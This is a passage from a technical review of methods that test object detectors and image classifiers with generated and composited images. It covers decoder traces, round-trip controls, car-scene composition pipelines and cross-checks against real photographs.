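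Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested classifiers trained on real photographs on the generated images. The classifiers did well, and did better on images from newer generators, so poor fine texture doesn't generally make an already trained classifier fail. If anything, a generated picture of a centred wolf is easier to classify than a typical photograph, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that the classifier is reliable. But these results are averages, and poor texture could still cause some of the exceptional failures that a search finds.

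They also trained an object detector, Faster R-CNN, on some of the same images. Average precision (AP) measures how well a detector finds objects without raising false alarms, on a scale from 0 to 100. On real photographs, the detector's AP was 20.2 after training on real images, 11.9 after training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.1 after training on images from Qwen-Image. So the decline also occurs when generated images are used to train object detectors. But the team didn't repeat the depth, patch, frequency or autoencoder experiments with a detector, so the role of fine detail there is unknown.

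### Each decoder has its own trace

Duan (2025), in *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection*, compared the frequency content of real photographs, autoencoder copies of those photographs, and fully generated images. The copies took on the same high-frequency features as images from the generator that used the same autoencoder, and these features differed between autoencoders.

Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, measured how specific these traces are to the decoder that left them. An image produced by a decoder hardly changes when it is passed through the same autoencoder again, while a photograph changes more. Pandey passed both kinds of image through eight autoencoders and compared each image with its copy, using the internal features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. He set the threshold so that 5% of real photographs would count as generated. The method caught 94% to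 100% of the images from four versions of Stable Diffusion when it used the exact decoder that had made them, but only 7% to 42% when it used a nearly identical version of that decoder.

The official repository for Stable Diffusion XL contains two versions of the autoencoder, whose weights differ only slightly. Pandey caught 7% of the model's images using one version, and all of them after switching to the other. An engineer who wants to reproduce a generator's trace therefore has to check the exact version of the decoder, not just the name of the model. Two generators with the same decoder share its trace, which limits how independent they are as checks on each other.

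A trace that a specialised method can find does not necessarily affect an object detector. In DINOv3, the same comparison worked well in the middle layers, but in the final layer it separated generated images from photographs hardly better than chance. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) likewise found that real-or-generated classifiers built on such models are "essentially blind" to photographs that have only been through an autoencoder. The trace could still affect object detectors, because many of them also use middle layers, particularly to find small objects.

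Ordinary processing also weakens the trace. One resize followed by JPEG compression, or a mild blur, lowered the scores of Pandey's trained classifiers by 19 to 27 percentage points. Test pipelines often resize images. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 pixels across to 384 lowers the highest frequency it can hold from 512 cycles to 192, and much of the decoder's finest detail never reaches the detector.

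### The round-trip control

An engineer can measure the decoder's effect on a particular detector directly, by passing unedited photographs through the generator's autoencoder and testing again. This round-trip control takes five steps:

1. Choose photographs that show the same kinds of object as the failing generated images, at about the same size in pixels.
2. Encode each photograph and decode it at once, with no prompt, noise or edit in between. Use the exact autoencoder of the generator.
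3. Give the original and the copy the same resizing, file format and compression as the generated test images.
4. Run the detector on both, and compare the boxes and confidence scores object by object.
5. Blur another copy of each photograph until it differs from the original about as much as the decoded copy does, and run the detector on that too.

The third step follows Uluirmak and Kurban (2026). In *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*, they made round-trip copies of photographs to test programs that detect manipulation, and saved every version of a photograph in the same format and quality so that compression could not explain a difference. A real-or-generated classifier wrongly flagged most of the authentic photographs that had only been passed through an autoencoder. The blurred copies in the fifth step come from Pandey, who used them to keep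 his classifiers from mistaking softness for a decoder's trace.

If the detector finds a pedestrian in the original and the blurred copy but not in the decoded copy, the decoder alone can cause a miss, and similar misses on generated images are suspect. If it misses the pedestrian in both altered copies, the likely cause is lost detail, which a poor lens or motion could also produce, so the engineer may have found a real weakness. If the decoded copy only lowers the confidence score, the decoder may still push a difficult case below the threshold. If nothing changes, the decoder's trace probably didn't cause the detector to fail on objects of that kind and size.

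Totals can hide some of the detections lost to the decoder. If a detector finds 950 of 1,000 pedestrians in the originals and 940 in the decoded copies, it may have lost 25 and gained 15. Even so, if the detector misses 30% of people doing handstands in generated pictures, a decoder that makes it miss 25 people in 1,000 is unlikely to be the main reason.

But the control leaves out everything that happens before decoding. An extra leg comes from the denoising, and a missing object may come from the prompt. Figures from Adamkiewicz and colleagues suggest how large these earlier effects can be. When the classifier was trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures instead of photographs, it lost 27.5 points of accuracy, and the autoencoder alone accounts for only 2.5 of them. The control may also understate the decoder's effect, because the decoder learned to handle the codes of real photographs,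 and codes produced by denoising may differ from those.

An engineer also can't run this test on the failing generated image itself. That image has already been through the decoder and would hardly change, so a repeated failure would be uninformative. GANs such as BigGAN have no autoencoder, and commercial generators may have one that outsiders can't access. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) faced this limit in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, where they tested vehicle detectors on 5,453 aerial images from Google's Imagen 3, a closed model available to them through a cloud service. They trained three kinds of detector on three real datasets each, and all nine did worse than their own average on generated urban scenes. A trace left by the generator could explain this only if it did more damage in urban scenes than in others, as it might where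 vehicles are small and crowded. However, the team also shrank the images from 1,024 pixels to 384, which would have weakened any such trace.

An engineer can still ask a closed model to edit a photograph without changing anything. This tests the denoising as well as the decoder, but it can't separate their effects.

### What such controls have found

*Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) is one of the few works to test an already trained classifier on images that an autoencoder has encoded and decoded. The images were chest X-rays, and the autoencoder came from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In a visual check, 100 of the copies averaged 4.51 out of 5 for quality, and none showed a problematic change to the diagnostic information. Yet the classifier's AUC for lung lesions (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.766 to 0.728. So an autoencoder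 can affect a trained model through changes that people consider harmless, at least on X-rays, which look little like most of the pictures the autoencoder learned from.

In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model that works directly on pixels to change the backgrounds of animal photographs. To test the effect of denoising alone, they also added noise to the same photographs and removed it without asking for any change. ResNet-50 lost 1.97 points of accuracy on these control images, compared with 13.35 when the diffusion model made the background more complex. Li and colleagues call the effect of the process negligible. That seems fair for some classifiers, but CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, lost 4.88 points on the control images and 15.28 with the complex background, so the process alone could account for almost a third of its loss. The method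 keeps restoring the animal from the original photograph, so the control mainly measures the effect of a repainted background.

The editing control in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* was less reassuring. When the editor redrew 500 pictures without removing anything, a vision-language model changed its answer in 3.6% of cases, compared with 9.4% when the editor removed an object. When the model reasoned step by step, the figures were 8.0% and 13.8%. Removing the object clearly had an effect of its own, but many of the changed answers were not responses to the missing object.

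No published study seems to have run the round-trip control on an object detector with an image generator's own autoencoder, and the closest results differ. *A PPO-Based Bitrate Allocation Conditional Diffusion Model for Remote Sensing Image Compression* (2026) used a diffusion model to compress and restore drone images. A YOLO11s detector's average confidence in the vehicles it found was 0.825 on the originals and 0.828 on the restored copies. But compression programs are designed to preserve the picture, and average confidence can stay the same even if the detector misses individual vehicles. In *Deep Generative Adversarial Compression Artifact Removal* (2017), strong JPEG compression lowered an object detector's mean average precision (mAP, the average of AP over all classes) by 14.2 points, partly because the compressed images lacked high frequencies.

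Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) come closest in design. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, they compared real street photographs with versions of the same views made by a neural renderer, which learns a 3D scene from photographs and can redraw it from any position. They tested three detectors that place boxes in 3D space. On the renderings, mAP fell from 32.2 to 13.5 for FCOS3D, from 38.6 to 20.2 for PETR and from 38.4 to 29.1 for BEVFormer. These losses don't predict the result of a round trip, because a renderer can distort a moving car far more than an autoencoder would. But they show that detectors can react very differently to the same artificial images, so an engineer would have to run the control again for each detector.

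Further training on some rendered images raised FCOS3D's score on renderings from 13.5 to 23.5, but lowered its score on photographs from 32.2 to 31.2. The renderings must therefore have contained enough information for it to find many of the objects it had missed. Training with added blur, noise and colour changes left its score on renderings at 13.5, so ordinary camera-like degradation was probably not the main cause of those misses.

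## Object boundaries in composed car scenes

Test images assembled from separately generated parts can go wrong where the parts meet. SCROD, a pipeline that Boreiko and colleagues built at Bosch and the University of Tübingen to find errors in object detectors, composes images this way. They wanted to set a car's type, colour, angle, size and surroundings independently, and text prompts gave them too little control. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a blue sports car rotated by 50 degrees on a grey background, it cropped the car, turned it the wrong way or confused the colours of the car and the background.

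### Five steps and the faults each can add

SCROD starts from a real photograph of a car seen from the side.

1. **Segment.** The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a segmentation model, cuts the car out. A poor cut can remove a mirror or leave a fringe of the old background.
2. **Recolour.** A program traces the edges in the cut-out. ControlNet, an add-on that makes a diffusion model follow such a guide, then generates a new car along those lines in the colour the prompt asks for. Everything between the lines is new, so paint and glass can look wrong. SAM cuts out the new car too, which is a second chance for a bad edge.
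3. **Rotate.** Zero-1-to-3, a diffusion model that redraws an object from another angle, turns the car, and another diffusion model enlarges the result. A side view doesn't show the front of a car, so after a quarter turn the model has to invent it.
4. **Scale and place.** A program shrinks the image and moves the car. This step uses no generative model, but it can leave the car too large for its surroundings.
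5. **Add a background.** The tester either keeps a plain colour or has an outpainting model generate a street. That model can enlarge the car, put it on the wrong ground or give it shadows that don't match the light on its body.

A fault from an early step usually stays in the image through the later steps. Boreiko and colleagues did not measure how often each kind of fault occurs.

### When the background model goes on painting the car

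Boreiko and colleagues call the enlargement of the car in the fifth step over-generation. Eshratifar, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Salient Object-Aware Background Generation using Text-Guided Diffusion Models*, call the same fault "object expansion" and relate it to how inpainting models learn. These models are trained on photographs with randomly placed gaps. A gap often cuts through an object, so filling it correctly means continuing the object. If a tester masks everything except a car, the model may extend the car as if it were part of something larger. In one of the paper's examples, a bench turned into a bed.

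Expansion here means the area the object gained, as a share of the whole image. For the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2.0, it averaged between 6% and 12% on five collections of pictures. Whether a test then wrongly records a miss depends on the car's original size. If a car fills 10% of the image, gains another 12% of the image, and its box grows in proportion, a correct box around the enlarged car has an IoU of only 0.45 with the original box and fails. A car that originally filled 20% would score 0.63 and pass. The detector might also correctly label the enlarged vehicle a bus.

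Both teams reduced the problem by showing their models complete objects in training. Boreiko and colleagues retrained an inpainting model on 19,721 photographs, hiding everything except selected whole objects. Eshratifar and colleagues also gave their model the object's outline as an extra input, which cut the average expansion by more than two-thirds.

The fault persists in newer generators. *InpaintDPO* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) had a range of models paint a background around a given object, then used two segmentation models, BiRefNet and SAM 2.1, to measure how far the object extended beyond its original shape.

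| Background model | Extension by BiRefNet | Extension by SAM 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 34.8% | 23.7% |
| SD3-ControlNet | 22.3% | 8.7% |
| BrushNet | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| Flux-Fill | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| InpaintDPO | 5.1% | 2.7% |

Qwen-Image-Edit is a general editing model, and such models often redraw the object itself. The figures also depend heavily on the segmentation model. BrushNet did better than SD3-ControlNet when measured with BiRefNet but worse when measured with SAM 2.1, so one such measurement isn't enough to choose a generator.

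### The car that became an airplane

Boreiko and colleagues first tested detectors on cars against plain backgrounds in 11 colours. They repeated each combination with 16 seeds, the numbers that fix a generator's random choices, so the view of the car varied slightly. The table shows error rates for the combinations they published. "Any" means the figure covers every size or every colour tested, depending on the column.

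| Car and angle | Shrunk by | Background | YOLOv5n | FCOS | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black sports car, −90° | any | blue | 98% | 90% | 96% | 94% | 83% |
| Sports car of any colour, −50° | 6 | grey | 70% | 50% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| Yellow sports car, 0° | 2 | grey | 94% | 31% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Pink smart car, −90° | 2 | any | 100% | 100% | 55% | 19% | 38% |
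| Sedan of any colour, 0° | 6 | blue | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all combinations | | | 59% | 30% | 17% | 27% | 7% |

Faster R-CNN got every sports car on the grey background wrong, while RetinaNet got 4% wrong. In the example Boreiko and colleagues show, Faster R-CNN reported an airplane for all 16 seeds. The error disappeared when they shrank the image by a factor of 4 instead of 6 and made the background black.

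Over-generation can't explain this error, because a plain background involves no outpainting. Faulty fine texture is also an unlikely cause, since the detector was right on the larger image, which kept more of the fine detail. A dark fringe left by the segmentation could explain the error, because it would be visible against grey but not against black. However, Boreiko and colleagues changed the size and the background together, so their example can't separate the two effects.

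The generator may not be the cause, because small objects and plain backgrounds are hard for detectors anyway. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five object detectors on altered COCO photographs. Shrinking an object within its own photograph roughly doubled the number of misses on average, and replacing the background with a solid colour increased misses by 13%.

Boreiko and colleagues also tested cars in generated scenes, since cars on the road don't appear against a flat grey field. FCOS classified a purple SUV on a foggy beach as a bus for all 16 seeds. When they shrank the image by a factor of 2 instead of 4.5, FCOS classified 13 of the 16 as cars. It also classified a purple coupé on a foggy street as a suitcase for all 16 seeds, but recognised the car every time when they turned it another 10 degrees. Faster R-CNN made no errors on either of the sets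 that FCOS got wrong.

### Does a failure of one detector clear the generator?

Boreiko and colleagues argue that errors found mainly in one detector are not caused by the generation process, because if an image didn't show a car, every detector should fail on it. PromptAttack, a related method for testing image classifiers, relies on the same argument.

YOLOv5x6 recognised every sports car on the grey background, so those pictures almost certainly contain something car-like. The same goes for the purple SUV, since Faster R-CNN would probably have reported a bus at least once if the background model had turned the SUV into one.

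But an artefact may affect only one detector. A fringe around a car could mislead a detector that relies on outlines and leave another unaffected, and the results would look just like a genuine weakness of the first detector. When Eshratifar and colleagues measured object expansion, they found a similar difference between segmentation models. Models that segment the most prominent object did extremely badly on outpainted images, while SAM did well. The team suspects that the outpainted images differed too much from the weaker models' training data. Lindström and colleagues found that object detectors can also differ in this way on neural renderings.

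In an invented example, a tester starts with three equally likely explanations for an error: the image shows no car, an artefact misled the detector, or the scene is hard. An error would be confined to one detector 5% of the time if there were no car, and 40% of the time under each of the other explanations. After the tester sees such an error, the probability that there is no car falls from 33% to 6%. The other two rise to 47% each, so the tester still can't tell whether an artefact or a hard scene caused the error.

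The choice of examples weakens the argument further. Boreiko and colleagues picked combinations where one of their three main detectors (FCOS, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) did much worse than the other two. A search through many combinations will find some large differences between detectors whatever the cause, so the published rows don't show how often errors are specific to one detector.

The row for black sports cars turned by 90 degrees doesn't fit the pattern. All five detectors failed on at least 83% of these images, which by Boreiko and colleagues' own reasoning means the generator may be at fault. The rotation model had to invent most of what is visible in that view. The researchers write that the images in this row show cars, but the picture they refer to belongs to the grey-background row.

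They also point to the low average error rates as evidence that detectors cope well with the generated images. That is fair for YOLOv5x6, whose error rate was 7%, but YOLOv5n's was 59%. Without comparison photographs of cars at the same sizes and angles on the same plain backgrounds, neither figure shows how much the generator contributed to the errors.

### What more seeds can rule out

Repeating a test with 16 seeds guards against random flaws in individual images. If such flaws independently ruined half the images, the chance of all 16 being ruined would be 1 in 65,536. When a detector fails on all 16, a tester can be 95% confident that it would fail on at least 83% of images made the same way. So the cause is present in most of the images, but it could still be an artefact of the image generator.

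A new seed changes only the steps that use it. On plain backgrounds, Boreiko and colleagues varied the rotated view, so a mirror lost in the first step would be missing for every seed. In the outpainted scenes, they kept one generated car and varied only the background. If the purple SUV had a malformed rear window, all 16 images would start from that window, and the 16 failures would amount to one test of the car in 16 settings.

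A fault can also recur in a step that varies. An outpainting model that has learned to extend objects into the area it fills will tend to do so whatever the seed, just as a rotation model that draws headlights poorly will keep doing so. A tester can catch more of these faults by starting from several photographs of the same type of car and changing the seed at every generative step, but a fault built into a model would remain.

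### BEV2EGO and the choice of a background model

SCROD places a single car in the centre of the picture. In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, the same researchers extend it to several cars with a pipeline called BEV2EGO. A tester lays out a road and cars on an overhead plan, and the program calculates where each car would appear to a street-level camera and from which angle. It needs the angle because moving a car sideways changes which side faces the camera. It then places cars made with SCROD in the picture, and a model generates the rest.

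The team set three criteria for a usable background model. Cars should keep their boundaries, they should stand in realistic places rather than on top of trees, and the image should have as few artefacts as possible. They compared four models on 120 two-car scenes, with nine images of each scene, using these measures:

- **SAM IoU** checks the boundary. SAM segments the car again after outpainting, starting from the centre of the original outline, and the score is the overlap between the old and new shapes.
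- **TIFA** checks the content. A model that answers questions about images has to confirm, for example, that there is an asphalt road and that the SUV is purple.
- **MS-SSIM and pixel distance** compare the car's pixels before and after outpainting. MS-SSIM measures similarity of structure at several scales, and pixel distance adds up the differences in value.

The ordinary inpainting model kept the car's pixels well but often enlarged the car or placed it in an impossible setting. ControlNet, trained to follow a map of the road, kept cars on the road but changed their pixels and sometimes their colour. The retrained model from SCROD changed the pixels even more and could put cars on trees or the sea. The team chose to combine ControlNet with the inpainting model. This combination had the best SAM IoU and TIFA scores and kept the pixels about as well as the alternatives.

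This comparison also casts doubt on SCROD's street scenes, since the purple SUV and the purple coupé both came from the retrained model. If that model altered a car's pixels, the detector received a slightly different car from the one the earlier steps had produced.

The measures also miss some artefacts. MS-SSIM and pixel distance only cover the area inside the car's original outline, so an image still gets a perfect score if the generator preserves every pixel there but adds a second bonnet outside it. The extra bonnet should lower the SAM IoU, but a seam or a missing shadow should not, and none of the TIFA questions cover those two faults. Average scores for a model also don't show which of its images are faulty.

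### Median scores and the comparison with real cars

The team then generated 1,200 two-car scenes, again with nine images each, and scored detectors with a metric they call the Mean Median Score. For each image, they take the detector's highest confidence in "car" among boxes whose overlap with the true position meets a threshold. They subtract the median over the nine images from 1, then average the results over several thresholds. If a detector gives a car a confidence of 0.9 in five images and misses it in four, the median is 0.9 and the score at that threshold is 0.1, or 10%. With one more miss, the median is 0 and the score is 100%.

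The median therefore protects against faults that affect a minority of the images. If an artefact that hid the car occurred independently in a fifth of all images, it would affect at least five of a scene's nine images in only 2% of scenes, compared with 98% if it occurred in four-fifths of all images. Even 2% matters when a tester looks for the worst scenes, because that is about 24 of the 1,200 scenes, and they would be near the top of the list.

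With the overlap threshold at 0.5, Faster R-CNN scored 11.2%, RT-DETR-l 17.6%, YOLOv5x6 31.5% and YOLOv5n 49.5%. The team finds this surprising because YOLOv5x6 has the highest average precision of these detectors on ordinary photographs. They conclude that testers should look at the scenes a detector handles worst as well as its average. But YOLOv5x6 had far fewer errors than Faster R-CNN on SCROD's plain backgrounds. It may be weaker on two-car scenes, more sensitive to the generated backgrounds, or less confident when it is right, which the Mean Median Score penalises.

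To compare these results with real images, the team cut two cars out of photographs and slid one in front of the other on six backgrounds, which gave 600 frames. They checked whether hiding more of the rear car affected detectors as it had in the generated scenes. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.91 for five detectors and 0.66 for the full set of ten models. They conclude that findings on generated images apply well to real ones.

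The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The "real" images are also composites, with outlines cut by SAM, so both sets can share the same boundary faults. The comparison covered only side views, which require the rotation model to generate the least new content. Rank correlation is also unaffected by the overall level of error, so the rankings would still match if the generator added 20 points to every detector's score.

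Occlusion is also difficult to compose. BEV2EGO places finished cut-outs, but other tools generate each object directly into the scene. *PICS* (2026) compares two of these, ObjectStitch and AnyDoor, and finds boundary artefacts in both when a new object partly covers an earlier one. AnyDoor often shrank the earlier object or merged the two. If a detector misses the rear car in such a picture, the cause may be the merged shapes rather than the occlusion.

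### Checks on composed scenes since 2025

Similarity scores are still a common check on generated scenes. In *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), Stable Diffusion XL generated surroundings for a picture of a car, and 6.58% of the images made an object detector fail. These images were about as similar to the original picture as the rest, which *AUTHENTICATION* cites as evidence that they were not especially unrealistic. But 6.58% of the 76 images compared is only five, so the comparison could reveal only a large difference. A narrow seam around the car would also barely change a score for the whole picture.

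Zlotnikov and colleagues checked their composites more thoroughly. When they moved objects from COCO photographs onto new backgrounds, all five detectors missed more of them, with increases from 90% to 227%. To test whether pasting was the cause, they ranked backgrounds by how often that type of object and scene occur together. Compared with the original photographs, the share of objects for which a detector produced a well-placed box at any confidence fell by only 3.6% for moderately common pairs, but by 22.5% for the least common. Every composite has cut edges, so edges alone can't easily explain the larger loss, unless they are more visible when object and background match badly.

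They also ranked the objects in 4,952 unaltered photographs in the same way. Again the detectors did best on moderately common pairs, and missed 29% to 66% more objects among the least common pairs. This is good evidence that detectors have trouble with unusual surroundings, but the pattern was weaker than in the composites, so some of the loss on the composites may not have been genuine. The trends persisted when they blended the edges differently.

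A tester can also run the model on each cut-out alone, as in *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), which measures how well models recognise objects in unlikely places. The paper accounts for objects that are hard to recognise anywhere by using each model's accuracy on the cut-outs against black, white and noise backgrounds. If a model fails on the cut-out alone, the failure can be explained without the new background.

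*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models, which plan a vehicle's path, instead of object detectors. The team rendered people and cars with a conventional 3D program, inserted them into real driving scenes and matched their blur and noise to the camera's. They confirmed with a program that nothing had changed outside the object and its shadow. The driving models reacted weakly or not at all, so the team had to show that this was not because the models treated the objects as artefacts.

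First, the team ran an object detector, D-FINE-X, which found 99.3% of the inserted objects. Like the earlier argument from other models, this check has a weakness, because a detector can recognise a figure that a driving model misses due to its odd lighting. The second check partly addresses this. The team took 308 scenes with a real stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the speed data given to three of the driving models. With 1.5 seconds to the vehicle, at most 1% of the plans were safe, although moderate braking would have been enough. Those three models therefore fail for cars even when no object is inserted. The team ran no such control for pedestrians.

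Wrong bounding boxes are easier to fix than bad object edges. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a set of edited vehicle pictures made for training detectors. An object detector drew new boxes on the edited pictures, and people corrected them by eye. The team also discarded pictures with altered silhouettes, merged vehicles or vehicles that the editing had added. Redrawing the boxes this way would stop a test from penalising a detector that correctly boxes an over-generated car, provided that a different detector draws them.

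Little is known about how often boundary faults remain after such checks. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists mismatched light, shadows and colour at the edges of pasted objects as known weaknesses of its training images. A visual check found no gross faults, but the team had not gathered the labelled composites needed for a formal assessment. Edges do not always make an object harder to find, and *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) examines whether a sharp edge alone can trigger a detection.

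## Repeating a failure with other generators and with real photographs

Changing the seed does not remove faults built into a generator. A tester can check for these faults by giving the same description to a different generator (a cross-generator check) or by testing the model on real photographs that fit the description. If one generator's faults caused the failure, the failure should then disappear.

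### Flies on flowers and crayfish in nets

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, tried both. Working at DeepMind, they tested the image classifier ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, with images from Google's Imagen. Their program looks for descriptions that make the classifier fail:

1. Generate many images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and record how often the classifier fails.
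2. Group the failures by the wrong label and by visual similarity.
3. Describe each group in a few short sentences with a captioning model, Flamingo. The caption has to begin with the plain prompt, so it always names the correct class.
4. Generate new images from the caption and measure the failure rate again. If the rate has risen, the caption describes a possible weakness.
5. Try each sentence of the caption alone, and drop adjectives, to find a shorter description that still raises the rate.

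The main results cover three classes picked at random, with one wrong label chosen for each. With plain prompts, the classifier called a fly a bee about once in 70,000 images. When the prompt put the fly on a flower, it did so about once in 140, or 497 times as often. It called a crayfish a chainlink fence about once in 210,000 images with plain prompts and once in 58 when the crayfish was in a net, or 3,721 times as often. Both multiples are so large mainly because the errors almost never happened with plain prompts. The effect was weaker in the third case, where a green background made the classifier 14 times as likely to call a Persian cat a snow leopard, but it still did so in only one image in about 31,000.

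To check that these failures did not come from faults in Imagen, Wiles and colleagues made 30 images per prompt for the fly and the crayfish with DALL-E 2 and again with Stable Diffusion. They also collected 30 photographs per description from Google Image Search.

| Source of the images | Failure counted | Plain description | With flower or net | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | fly called a bee | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.002 |
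| DALL-E 2 | crayfish called a chainlink fence | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion | any failure on a fly | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | any failure on a crayfish | 4 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 0.002 |
| Web photographs | fly called a bee | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0.49 |
| Web photographs | crayfish called a chainlink fence | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.11 |

The p-values, which the team did not report, come from a two-sided Fisher's exact test. They give the probability that chance alone would split the failures at least this unevenly. For example, all four crayfish photographs that the classifier called fences had nets in them. If the net made no difference, the chance that all four would be among the 30 photographs with nets is 30/60 × 29/59 × 28/58 × 27/57, or 0.056. The chance that all four would be among the other 30 is the same, so the p-value is 0.11.

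Only two of the six rows are convincing on their own. One of them is the Stable Diffusion crayfish, for which the team reports the total number of failures but not how many were fences. The photographs are more persuasive together than separately, because all six errors occurred with the flower or the net, and chance would produce a result this one-sided only about 3% of the time. So there is some evidence that the failures are real, but much less than the multiples of 497 and 3,721 imply.

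### Why the 30-image checks are hard to read

Thirty images could not have refuted the finding. If the classifier had made the bee error on DALL-E 2's flies on flowers at the same 0.72% rate as on Imagen's, a set of 30 would have had an 81% chance of containing no bee errors. For the crayfish, the chance is 59%. The check succeeded only because the classifier made the bee error on 30% of DALL-E 2's images.

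The counting rules differed, but that explains very little of the gap. On Imagen's pictures, the team counted a failure only if the classifier's top three guesses included neither the right class nor a close relative. On DALL-E 2's, they seem to have used the top guess alone, while accepting lobsters and crabs as correct answers for crayfish. When they repeated the Imagen test using only the top guess, the rates were 0.58% for bees and 2.09% for fences. DALL-E 2's flies on flowers must have looked much more like bees to the classifier, and the numbers don't show why.

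The generators also differ when the images have no flower. The classifier failed to recognise 12 of DALL-E 2's 30 plain flies, but only 0.48% of Imagen's under the more lenient rule. With a flower, it failed to recognise 16 of DALL-E 2's flies. That increase is well within chance (p = 0.44), but a tester who looked only at the 16 failures would conclude that flowers are a serious problem. The evidence that flowers have an effect comes from the bee errors rather than the total number of failures.

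A plain prompt is not a neutral baseline either. The same classifier failed on 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish in ImageNet's own test photographs, far higher rates than on Imagen's images. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen draws unusually typical examples. But it can also draw rare ones too often. They cite an estimate that one crayfish in 10,000 turns blue, yet nine of the 100 crayfish they inspected from a plain prompt were blue.

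Some of the classifier's apparent errors may be the generator's. Imagen drew something from the wrong family of objects in 1.45% of 2,000 images made from plain prompts for 200 classes, twice the rate at which the classifier labeled flies on flowers as bees. Most of the 200 classes came out reliably, and nothing suggests that flies were a problem. But because photographs of bees on flowers are common, a generator trained on them might sometimes draw a bee when prompted for a fly on a flower. The classifier would then be right to label it a bee, and a second generator that made the same mistake would seem to confirm the classifier's failure.

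### Thirty-six more descriptions

An appendix to the same work reports a larger comparison with photographs. Wiles and colleagues used Imagen again to find 36 more pairs of a class and a wrong label. For each description, they downloaded the first 100 Google Image Search results and ran five versions of ResNet-50 on them.

In six of the pairs, the error appeared on photographs and became more common with the added condition. For example, the classifiers labeled 1.1% of robins as hummingbirds, and 10.3% when the robins were flying. They labeled 0.4% of lighthouses as submarines, and 2.7% when the lighthouses were on a small island at the horizon.

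The other 30 pairs produced no such errors on photographs, with or without the condition. The team suggests that 100 photographs were probably too few. That is plausible for rare errors, but 12 of the 30 had occurred in more than 3% of Imagen's images, and an error that common would have a more than 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100 photographs. The classifier had mistaken 42% of Imagen's white, fluffy feather boas for Maltese dogs, and 75% of its white envelopes with a red dot for ping-pong balls. These rates are probably rough, since the first, 41.67% before rounding, is what 5 failures in 12 images would give. But even if the true rate were 10%, 100 photographs would almost always include at least one error.

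So either Imagen drew feather boas that looked more like dogs than real ones do, or the search results did not match the descriptions. The team downloaded the photographs automatically, so mismatches are likely, especially for something as specific as an envelope with one red dot. If a person had checked which photographs matched their descriptions, the 12 cases could have shown how often a failure on generated images is spurious.

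### The orange minivan in a snowy forest

SCROD's argument based on disagreement between models came from an earlier method, PromptAttack, which starts from a list of conditions instead of a set of failures. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) used PromptAttack to test five ImageNet classifiers on minivans in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*. They listed possible viewpoints, sizes, colours, kinds of weather and backgrounds, which together make 18,720 combinations. They tested 1,230, chosen so that every combination of values for any three of the five properties appeared at least once.

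PromptAttack used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make 16 images for each description, then ranked the descriptions by the classifier's median error. As in BEV2EGO, the median guards against faults in a minority of the images, here up to seven.

One of the highest-ranked descriptions was a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. The classifier VGG16 called 25% of these images snowplows, while the newer ConvNeXt-B called only 1% snowplows. Metzen and colleagues took ConvNeXt-B's success as a sign that the images did show minivans. They then searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, for the closest real matches and selected 16 by hand. VGG16 called eight of them snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B called six snowplows.

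The photographs confirm that classifiers can mistake real orange minivans in snow for snowplows, so the failure doesn't depend on Stable Diffusion's faults. But the generated images were badly misleading about ConvNeXt-B's error rate. If its true rate on such photographs were 1%, six errors in 16 would be practically impossible. Given the small sample, its rate on photographs chosen this way is probably between 15% and 65%, and VGG16's between 25% and 75%, so the photographs don't show that either model is better.

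One possible reason is that Stable Diffusion drew minivans that were easier to recognise than real ones, as Imagen seems to have done with flies. ConvNeXt-B might recognise a clean, typical minivan on snow but not a dirty one half hidden by a snowbank. The gap could also come from the search program, which ranked photographs by similarity to the description and may have favoured boxy orange work vehicles that look like snowplows. In either case, a tester who trusted the generated images would have missed a weakness that ConvNeXt-B shares with VGG16.

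The comparison lacks a baseline, because the team doesn't report how often the models misclassified photographs of ordinary minivans as snowplows. Sixteen more photographs, all of ordinary minivans, would have been enough. If the models had misclassified none of them as snowplows, the p-value would have been 0.002 for VGG16 and 0.02 for ConvNeXt-B.

### When a different generator misses a real failure

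Metzen and colleagues also tested PromptAttack on errors they had planted themselves. They built classifiers that separate cars from trucks and made each one tend to label one particular combination, such as a red van in a forest, as a truck. They then used PromptAttack to search for that combination among 100. The search succeeded far more reliably with Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with the newer versions 2 and 2.1.

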